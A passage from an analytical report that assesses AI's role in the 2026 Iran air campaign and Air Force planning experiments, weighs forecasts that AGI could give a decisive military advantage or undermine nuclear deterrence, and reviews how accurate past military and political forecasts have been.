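| End its support for allied militias | Weakened, but Hezbollah in Lebanon refused to disarm |
| Let Iranians "take over" their government | The strikes killed the supreme leader, and his son replaced him |
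| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Still largely closed |

The strait, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil, was open before the war, so the last aim was to undo a consequence of the attack. Trump had predicted that the war would last four or five weeks. A ceasefire began on 8 April, heavy strikes resumed in July, and later that month Trump suspended the bombing after his senior officers advised that it had reached the limits of what it could achieve, according to CNA's *Iran says it still controls strait, not seeking talks* (2026).

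### Did AI-aided air power fail?

Arquilla argues that air forces have tried since the 1940s to win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, and have seldom succeeded without help from other forces. He says Air Force generals and other Pentagon officials have told him they hope AI will finally make this work. In his view, the bombing of Iran "clearly failed to cow Tehran into submission", and the Air Force's obsession with speed is to blame for the strike on the school in Minab. He would rather use AI to support troops and ships, as Ukraine does.

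His critics can fairly reply that Maven's job was to find targets quickly and match them with weapons, and by most accounts it did that. A month into the war, the Council on Foreign Relations called the damage to Iran's military "unquestionable". American and Israeli aircraft flew over Iran largely unchallenged, and by May the war had killed 13 American service members, very few for a campaign of 13,000 targets. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that Iran could no longer send drones in swarms. On this reading, the campaign fell short because its leaders chose aims that bombing could not achieve, however good the targeting software.

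Weapons shortages support this defense. According to the Stimson Center, the United States used more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about a third of its stock, and up to 60 percent of its Patriot interceptors. The Air Force wants AI to help it hit 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, with one Tomahawk per target, the prewar stock would last about three hours.

But if the supply of bombs and the choice of aims limited what the campaign could achieve, as this defense of AI holds, then faster targeting can't have mattered much to the outcome. Arquilla has shown that AI-aided bombing was not sufficient for victory, but not that it was useless. Without Maven, more Americans might have died or the campaign might have hit fewer launchers, and nobody has estimated either effect.

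Arquilla also applies a stricter test to the bombing of Iran than to Ukraine's drones. He judges the bombing by whether Iran gave in and the drones by whether they slow Russia down, though Russia has not given in either.

### Experiments with AI planners

An experiment can provide the comparison that a war lacks by giving people and software the same problem. The US Air Force ran three such experiments in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Private companies supplied the software, and the task was battle management, or deciding which aircraft and weapons should do what as a situation changes.

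In the second experiment, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and gave 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone, according to the Air Force's Henley (2025). Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour (DefenseScoop). That is about 300 solutions per problem from each company, and a commander can use only one, so the number of options is a poor measure of advantage.

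About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this to more than 90 percent, but nobody measured the higher figure in the experiment. The companies had only two weeks to write their code. General Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that this left no time for "all the checks and balances" a real system would need.

The third experiment, in Las Vegas that September, gave hypothetical problems to AI tools from about half a dozen companies and to military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain. Some problems were routine, such as planning an air strike, and others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled navy ship that was adrift. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reported that the best tool was faster than the staff and made fewer errors. According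 to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, the software took tens of seconds to do work that took people minutes or tens of minutes.

The speed advantage is surely real. The claim about errors is less certain, because it concerns the best of several tools. If six tools were all exactly as good as the human team, and only luck separated the scores, the best tool would still beat the humans six times in seven. The evidence would be much stronger if the same tool won on many separate problems, or if the Air Force had picked the winning tool before the test.

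The experiments also left out most of what makes targeting hard in war. The combat was simulated, so the planners faced no real enemy and were not responsible for anyone's life. A test that scores only the plan would not reveal errors in old target data, like the one in Minab. It also cannot show whether planning was what limited a campaign. In Iran, the shortage of bunker busters seems to have mattered more than planning.

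### What a proper assessment would need

Like the Gulf War surveyors, anyone assessing AI in the Iran war would have to work without the enemy's records. But they could use a software record of how officers chose each target, which earlier surveyors lacked.

Assessors should start with Maven's logs and find out, for each of the 13,000 targets, whether a person or the software proposed it, how long the review took, what the reviewers changed, and what the strike hit. The targeting platform warned officers about old intelligence, so assessors could also count how often people dismissed these warnings and how often the target then turned out to be wrong. They should inspect a random sample of strikes, because looking only at the ones journalists exposed would give a badly skewed error rate.

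Assessors would also need a baseline without AI. They could give the raw intelligence for a few hundred of the same targets to analysts who have no AI tools and do not know what happened, then compare their speed and mistakes with Maven's. The Pentagon could still do this if it has kept the data. Comparing 2026 with 2003 is not enough, because satellites, drones and weapons have all changed since then, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that militaries have been building AI into targeting for nearly a decade. The effect of slower targeting on the war itself would be harder to estimate, and Stephen Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting suggest that it would depend on how well the Iranians fought.

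Ukraine may be the easier case to assess. Attack drones carry cameras, so its forces should have video of many attacks, including failures. Its units also received AI guidance at different times.

The official inquiry that Congress has pressed hardest for covers only the strike on the school. The Pentagon gave it to a general from outside Central Command, a sensible protection against sponsor bias. But lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command, whose own strike was under review, then held on to it. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and needed further examination. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were still asking in July to see the findings.

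## Forecasts that AI will bring decisive military advantage

The boldest forecasts concern AI that is much stronger than the software used in Iran and can design weapons, break into networks and do scientific research by itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence means one far better than people at nearly all of them. Some forecasters think the first country to build such a system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a large enough lead to overpower all its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014).

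Anyone who predicts that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage is predicting that it will be enough for victory, as Douhet predicted of bombers. The idea has reached governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI first. An article in Lawfare observed that many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive, and gave Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as an example.

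### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

The best-known forecast of decisive military advantage from AI is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It forecast AI that could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At about ten times the earlier pace, a country two years ahead would have weapons about 20 years more advanced than its rivals'.

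He used the Gulf War to illustrate the effect of such a lead. He estimated that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology and called the difference "utterly and completely decisive". The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones.

Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of only months might be enough for a decisive advantage. Six months of research at ten times the normal pace would produce only five years of progress, and matching the technological gap of the 1991 Gulf War in that time would require research at least 40 times faster than normal. For short leads, he argued instead that superhuman hacking could shut down an enemy's forces.

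The Gulf War supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than he thought. He wrote that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, when attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as defenders. But Air Force surveyors estimated that Iraq's army in the theater was less than half the size commanders had believed, and far smaller than the coalition's. In Stephen Biddle's simulations, the same American technology did not produce an easy victory against an enemy who dug in and kept watch. The war was also decisive only for a limited aim. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, whereas Aschenbrenner wrote that those with superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't", including rivals with nuclear weapons.

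Some of the essay's other forecasts can now be checked. In the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found those with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The military forecast remains untested because nobody has built superintelligence.

### Wonder weapons and strategic monopoly

RAND's version is more cautious. Mitre (2025) warned a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. He asked senators to imagine a model equal to a million of the world's best programmers. It might find and exploit flaws in an enemy's networks so well that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the enemy unable to strike back through cyberspace. The enemy would still have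 its missiles, so even this weapon would not amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

Mitre said only that this might happen, and gave no date. In the same testimony, he said the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. A wonder weapon would break that pattern, so a forecaster who thinks one is likely needs evidence that AI is an exception. Mitre urged officials to look for such evidence by experimenting with AI and searching for possible paths to a wonder weapon.

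Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguished two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies in most conflicts but could not stop them from firing nuclear weapons. It might gain this dominance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, or with new kinds of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly", which is equivalent to a decisive strategic advantage, could also neutralize its enemies' nuclear forces and control their fate.

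*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a route to decisive advantage through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research completely. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person. That is nominally equivalent to a million researchers, but the paper assumes it would speed up progress only tenfold, enough to fit a decade of AI development into a year. A state that had superintelligence to itself might then overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs.

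They do not expect any state to get that far unopposed. A rival that saw a monopoly coming would sabotage the project, first with covert operations and cyberattacks and eventually perhaps by bombing datacenters. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believed in 2025 that it already existed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) replied that AI projects might become very hard to sabotage, which would leave rivals able to threaten only missile attacks, a dangerously unstable situation.

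### RAND's four competitions

Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND asked a humbler question in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). They examined four contests that run through most wars, and ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarized what they concluded:

- In the contest between quantity and quality, AI favors large numbers of cheap robotic weapons over a few expensive ones.
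- In hiding and finding, AI helps finders to combine data from many sensors, but hiders can use it to coordinate decoys and fake radio traffic.
- In command, neither total central control nor fully independent swarms will win out, because units at the front know things that headquarters does not, and the reverse.
- In cyber conflict, attackers have the edge today, but AI that writes code with fewer flaws could help defenders more.

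The first conclusion relies on a model from the First World War, Lanchester's square law. The model assumes that each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting and how lethal each one is. The strength of a force is then

lethality × number²

In the study's example, 300 fighters that are each nine times as lethal as their opponents meet 950 cheap drones. The fighters score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones score 950² = 902,500, so the drones win, with about 300 left. By the study's estimate, China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. If the 300 fighters cost as much as J-20s, the drone force would cost about a third less than the fighter force.

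The square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy. If they meet in small groups, one after another, strength is closer to lethality times number. The fighters then score 2,700 and the drones 950. To match the fighters, the drones would need nine times as many aircraft, at nearly twice the fighters' total cost. Whether large numbers of cheap drones win therefore depends on how the battle unfolds, which the model assumes rather than predicts.

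Burdette and colleagues also expect the fog of war to persist, partly because even a superintelligent system cannot analyze information it does not have. They add that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This second reason is weaker, since a commander can usually manage with a good approximate answer.

The study forecasts that the side that reorganizes its forces best will gain the advantage, and that no single invention will be decisive. This resembles what happened with tanks more than what Douhet expected of bombers.

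### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot impose its will on Russia over anything the Russians care about enough, because they could respond with nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment used this example on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. They described three ways to defeat a rival's deterrent:

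1. Destroy all its nuclear weapons in one surprise attack.
2. Disable the networks through which its leaders would order a launch.
3. Build missile defenses that can stop whatever survives.

They think AI will help with all three but probably not enough. Submarines are the hardest target. AI could combine sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar to pick out faint traces, but seawater blocks most signals and the search covers tens of millions of square miles. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines. Missing one boat could be fatal, since it may carry 200 warheads. Missile launchers on trucks are easier to find, but their owners can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive faster, and none of that requires advanced AI.

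Missile defense is expensive and difficult. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Aschenbrenner had pointed out that Israel and its allies shot down "99%" of some 300 Iranian missiles in 2024. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1 percent that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

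Command networks may be the weakest point, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy are least sure about them. Some bunkers are 700 meters underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters telling the captain what to do if the country has been destroyed. But AI could find flaws in the networks themselves. An attacker would have trouble checking that its malware worked, though, because testing it on the real network might look like the start of a war.

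A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why that uncertainty matters. Let V be the value of disarming the enemy, D the damage from retaliation, I the cost of the attack and π the probability that the attack succeeds. The attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If retaliation would kill 50 million of the attacker's people and we ignore I, an attacker who is 99 percent sure of success needs a prize worth about 500,000 lives, and one who is 90 percent sure needs a prize worth 5.6 million. Reaching even 90 percent is hard. If the enemy has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking them all is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Without using the formula, the LessWrong essay *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* similarly concluded that a country with a large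 technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but not with enough certainty to justify trying.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the best case that AI could bring decisive advantage. He agrees that an attacker must do everything at once, but argues that the obstacle is money. In the Cold War, a missile cost far less than the interceptor needed to stop it, so a country building defenses would lose a spending race. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work in aerospace and cut costs tenfold for the leading country. That country could then afford satellites that detect submarines by their wakes or with lasers, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rivals would still pay the old prices for countermeasures.

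His numbers do not quite support his conclusion. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, and the balance flips when interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut brings the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender must also pay to stop decoys.

The tenfold cut is itself a stretch. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, the cost of building and launching the hardware would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks it could, because much of the price of parts pays for design and testing. In his example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 but may contain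 parts worth a few thousand. That is plausible for some components, and satellite prices over the next few years will show whether it holds more widely.

The main disagreement is about how quickly and cheaply the side with weaker AI can respond. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect a cycle of moves and countermoves, but concede that very fast AI progress could break it. A Cold War example supports their view. For parts of the 1960s, 70s and 80s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but never well enough for a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, also expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

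Deterrence will therefore probably survive a lead of a year or two, but Rendall and colleagues warn that states worried about a first strike might be quicker to launch in a crisis.

### What each forecaster is committed to

The table shows how large a lead each claim requires, when the claim should come true, and what would count against it. The forecasters rarely said what would prove them wrong, so the last column is inferred from their arguments.

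| Claim | Lead needed | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: superintelligence brings complete dominance | One to three years, perhaps months | About 2030 | A country leads by two years and its rivals still deter it |
| Mitre: AGI might produce a wonder weapon | Being first | None | Defenders fix the flaws before anyone can use them on a large scale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a bid for monopoly provokes sabotage | Sole possession of superintelligence | None for the monopoly | A state races openly for superintelligence and nobody interferes |
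| Burdette and colleagues: cheap mass beats a few costly weapons | In reorganizing, not in AI itself | None | Small, expensive forces keep winning in realistic trials |
| Pimpale: an AI leader could afford a disarming strike | A large lead in AI | Mid-2030s | Aerospace costs fall by much less than ten times |

Aschenbrenner and Pimpale deserve credit for giving dates. Pimpale's claim is the easiest to check early, because prices move long before anyone fights a war. Aschenbrenner's is hard to check because his condition may never occur. If China stays within a few months of the United States, a lack of American dominance would not show that he was wrong about what a longer lead would bring.

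### The airmen's mistakes, repeated

Many writers still use "decisive" without saying what would be decided. Annett (2026) wrote in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay for the National Defense University, that superior decision-making and speed "will prove to be decisive", a claim no event could contradict. The term "AI" is nearly as vague. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that it covers facial recognition, planning software and drones that pick their own targets, each with its own limits. A forecast about "AI" could come true for one and fail for the others.

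The forecasters also tend to predict the damage a weapon would do but not how the target's government would respond. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's power grid would be terrible for its people, but its government might fight on, as Iran's did in 2026. An online summary of the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* notes that the United States had unchallenged superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and still lost. North Korea resists pressure from the United States and South Korea, whose combined economies are about a thousand times larger than its own.

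Recent forecasters account for adaptation better than the airmen of the 1930s did. Burdette and colleagues assume that the side trying to hide will have AI too, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to fight back before the weapon exists. Aschenbrenner's forecast of American dominance depends on much better security at American labs. He thought they were so poorly guarded that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model. He recognized that such a theft would erase the lead his argument requires just when it mattered most, and he wanted the labs locked down.

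Several of the forecasters have a commercial interest in their predictions. Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the Pentagon, wrote in *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) that the first nation to fully use AI agents in military decisions "will shape the course of the 21st century". It compared the advantage to making three moves in chess for every one of the opponent's. But faster decisions are worth much less to a military that lacks the weapons to carry them out, as the Americans found in Iran when they were short of bunker-busting bombs. The company also wrote that systems for faster decisions are almost always the most cost-efficient way to gain military advantage. Buyers should treat that claim as advertising until an independent party has compared these systems with extra munitions.

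Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others, though its warning against racing for a monopoly does not obviously help an AI company. Aschenbrenner started an AI investment fund after writing his essay, so the fund cannot explain what he wrote, but he now gains if investors believe it. The fund manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. RAND does much of its work for the US military, which makes its 2026 study more persuasive where it recommends that the military give up habits it likes, such as buying small numbers of superb aircraft.

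The commonest mistake is to compare the AI leader with only one alternative, in which its rivals have nothing comparable. The game theorists who wrote *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* simply assume that the first state to reach AGI will dominate the others completely, and their model then finds that deterrence fails. But the leader could face very different rivals:

- One is six months behind and has AI nearly as good.
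- One has stolen the leader's model and runs it on its own chips.
- One has mediocre AI but hundreds of nuclear warheads and thousands of decoys.

The same lead in AI would matter a great deal against a rival with no capabilities of its own, but might matter very little against a capable one. A forecast of decisive advantage is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rival.

### Why AI might still be different

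None of this shows that the forecasts are wrong. Britain had several years to build its radar before the bombers came. If AI develops much faster than aircraft did, defenders may not have that much time to prepare.

AI is developing faster than experts expected. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts whose combined estimate gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. That month the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually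 every task before 2028.

The main evidence for the forecast is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is itself a counterfactual claim. But the forecast has a date and a probability, and its outcome will be clear within about 13 months.

If AI research speeds up tenfold, a country with a six-month head start makes five years of progress at the old pace in that time. But if a rival gets the same speed-up six months later, it reaches each advance six months after the leader, so the leader has only half a year to use each new weapon before its rival has one. Satellites and submarine-hunting drones take longer than that to build in large numbers, unless AI speeds up factories as well. Software takes almost no time to copy, so a short lead should matter most in hacking and codebreaking.

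The atomic bomb is the strongest historical reason to take the forecasters seriously. Once both superpowers had large arsenals, war between them became close to suicidal, and each planned its foreign policy around avoiding it. The surveyors measured the bomb by how many ordinary bombers could have done the same damage, and by that measure it was just a way to burn cities with fewer planes. Critics who had rightly learned from Germany that airmen exaggerate could easily have concluded that atomic bombs were overrated too, and they would have been badly wrong.

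The bomb did not give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, though. During the American monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which Soviet spies helped to shorten, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and usually a pacifist, proposed exploiting the lead with a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, but American leaders chose not to do so. AI could likewise change war completely without making any one country dominant.

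### Two checks from 2026

Two events in 2026 gave an early look at how long a lead in hacking or codebreaking might last. In April, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. The model was the closest thing so far to the wonder weapon Mitre had described a year earlier.

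*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. An attacker who wants to disable a whole country's networks has to both find and exploit flaws. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would catch up in about seven months. A lead of that length is within the "mere months" that Aschenbrenner thought might be decisive, but Anthropic used its lead to help defenders. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

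The review covers only one model and uses only public evidence, so it would miss a stronger model that a government had kept secret. Being ahead of a trend on tests also doesn't show that a model can attack a defended military network, where the attacker needs access that can last for months undetected.

The second event is more directly relevant to military advantage. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each had been testing an unreleased model. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cybersecurity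 agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

A state that could secretly read its rivals' messages would have a real military advantage, as the United States did when it read Japan's in the Second World War. In this case, two companies made such discoveries at around the same time, which suggests that neither would have been the only one to know for long. This evidence is limited because the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Both are also American, so the timing is little help in judging how far behind a Chinese laboratory might be.

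Announcing the discovery shortened the advantage further, because it showed every government that it needed to change its cryptography. Defenders had begun to act before the announcement. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards, and both companies plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. A determined organization would therefore be exposed for up to seven months. Slower ones will be vulnerable for longer, and switching cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

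The American government also knew about the weaknesses before its rivals did. The value of that head start depends on how soon other countries' laboratories would have found the same weaknesses, which nobody outside those laboratories knows.

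## How accurate forecasts of war and military technology have been

It is too early to check most forecasts of AI's military effects, but many similar predictions made about other weapons in the 1990s had a deadline of 2020. Researchers have also scored tens of thousands of judgments by political experts, intelligence analysts and officials. Some of these results are much better than the failures of the interwar airmen would suggest.

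### Whether the technology will exist

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tested 81 forecasts of what would be available by 2020. The forecasts came from an army study project, a think tank report, a magazine article, a book by the Brookings analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. One forecast was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

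Much of the forecasts' wording was vague, so Kott and Perconti discarded statements that nobody could grade, such as "growing role of information", and removed the caveats from the rest, changing "possible if research goes well" to "will be available". They counted a technology as available if anyone in any advanced country had demonstrated a complete and tested system, put one on sale or used one in the field, even experimentally. Ten senior army scientists then graded the statements in their own fields from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, with partial credit in between.

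The forecasts' average grade was 0.76. Those about information technologies, such as sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, and those about physical ones, such as guns, armor and vehicles, averaged 0.65. An older study that Kott and Perconti cite found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the others. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting AI, which is an information technology.

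Kott and Perconti also cite a review in which only 14 percent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. But the reviewers required the event to happen near the predicted date, which for a 20-year forecast meant between years 14 and 26, while Kott and Perconti accepted anything that had appeared by 2020, however early.

Someone who declared all 81 statements certain and was right 76 percent of the time would have a Brier score of about 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from giving every statement a 50 percent chance. For the physical technologies, the score would be 0.35, worse than either. The original forecasters hedged, so these are not their scores, but they show how much accuracy a forecast loses when readers ignore its caveats, as British officials did with casualty estimates in the 1930s.

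The list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. The thriller put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon said that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one.

Everyone who graded the forecasts worked for the US Army, whose research managers would like to believe that long-range forecasts are useful. Some of the forecasters were also army officers, and forecasts by people who help decide what the army develops are partly plans. Kott and Perconti's own main reservation was that they had not counted the new technologies that nobody had predicted.

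The record also helps check newer forecasts. In a 2022 survey by IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, experts expected all twelve of the military technologies they considered to be usable on the battlefield by 2040 in the United States, Russia and China. If each had a 0.76 chance, independently of the others, the chance of all twelve would be about 4 percent. The chances are surely not independent, which raises the figure, but the experts were probably still too confident.

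### O'Hanlon grades his own homework

In a book published in 2000, O'Hanlon argued against the then-popular idea that a "revolution in military affairs" was under way. Supporters of this idea pointed to the rapid doubling of computing power and claimed that rockets, vehicles and much else were starting to improve at similar rates. O'Hanlon predicted how far each of 29 technologies would advance by 2020, and later graded the predictions in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018).

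He used only three grades. "Moderate" meant that performance improved by up to roughly 20 percent, and "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 percent. "Revolutionary" meant that a technology could do important battlefield tasks that were previously impossible. He admitted that the terms were subjective.

| Grade predicted in 2000 | Technologies | Still right in 2018 | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | None |
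| High | 8 | 0 | Seven down to moderate, robotics up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | Radar and missiles up to high |

O'Hanlon concluded that his cautious view had been "generally borne out", and on his main point he was right. In his companion forecast for 2020 to 2040, O'Hanlon (2018) wrote that only computers and robotics, among the technologies, had undergone revolutionary change. But he got only 19 of the 29 grades right, and someone who had written "moderate" in every row would have got 24. That person would also have missed computers and robotics, the changes a defense ministry most needed to know about, so a simple count of correct grades is a poor way to judge such a forecast.

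The table omits his worst error. He had expected the revolution in computers but not how vulnerable to hacking it would make the weapons that relied on them, and he thought this vulnerability might be the most consequential development of the period. He found it hardest to foresee how several technologies would combine and how armed forces would respond to them, and both matter a great deal for AI.

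How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is graded. In 2018 O'Hanlon thought that drones had been important in niches but had generally not displaced older systems. Laird (2026) reports in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* that by August 2026 O'Hanlon was describing a "close fight revolution", based on evidence from Ukraine and Iran, though he still saw limits to what drones could replace.

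### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political forecasting over almost 20 years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that it gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position, and the expert divided ten points among them. Fixing the outcomes beforehand left little room to argue later about what a forecast had meant.

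In Tetlock's study, the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) points out that the study did not show that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although people often summarize it that way, and that it had no data on whether forecasts beyond a few years were futile.

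Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022. On nuclear proliferation, specialists were clearly more accurate than the other forecasters, and both were more accurate than someone who always gave the true average rate of change. Specialists in border disputes had no clear advantage over other forecasters, and accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast over longer time spans for borders as for nuclear proliferation.

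The groups were tiny, and 65 percent of the answers were zero. Still, the study is rare evidence that some security questions can be predicted decades ahead. But it covered slow changes in countries the researchers had already picked as plausible candidates, and a sudden military lead from a new technology is a different sort of event.

### Intelligence analysts and officials

Intelligence analysts have a better forecasting record than their reputation suggests. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 Canadian analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. In internal drafts, the analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two outside experts judged the outcomes.

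The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. They were also underconfident, and events they gave a 75 percent chance happened about nine times in ten. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found similar skill and the same underconfidence in forecasts made in words. It found no support for the idea that the questions had mostly been easy.

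Mandel and Barnes had to leave out many forecasts. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too imprecise to judge clearly whether they had come true, and others had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes reran the calculation with middling values for the missing cases, the scores were still good. They did not score conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), which made up 15 percent of the judgments in the reports. Most forecasts of AI military advantage are also conditional.

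National security officials are often overconfident when they answer quickly. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officers and civilians from more than 40 NATO allies and partners at four military colleges. Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials thought were 90 percent likely to be true were true only 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

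The table compares the average Brier scores with those of simple rules. Scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Who made the judgments | Average score | Score of a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence analysts | 0.074 | 0.240, always giving the average rate |
| Nuclear proliferation specialists | 0.034 | 0.078, always giving the average rate |
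| Border dispute specialists | 0.097 | 0.128, always giving the average rate |
| Officials at military colleges | 0.280 | 0.250, always saying 50 percent |

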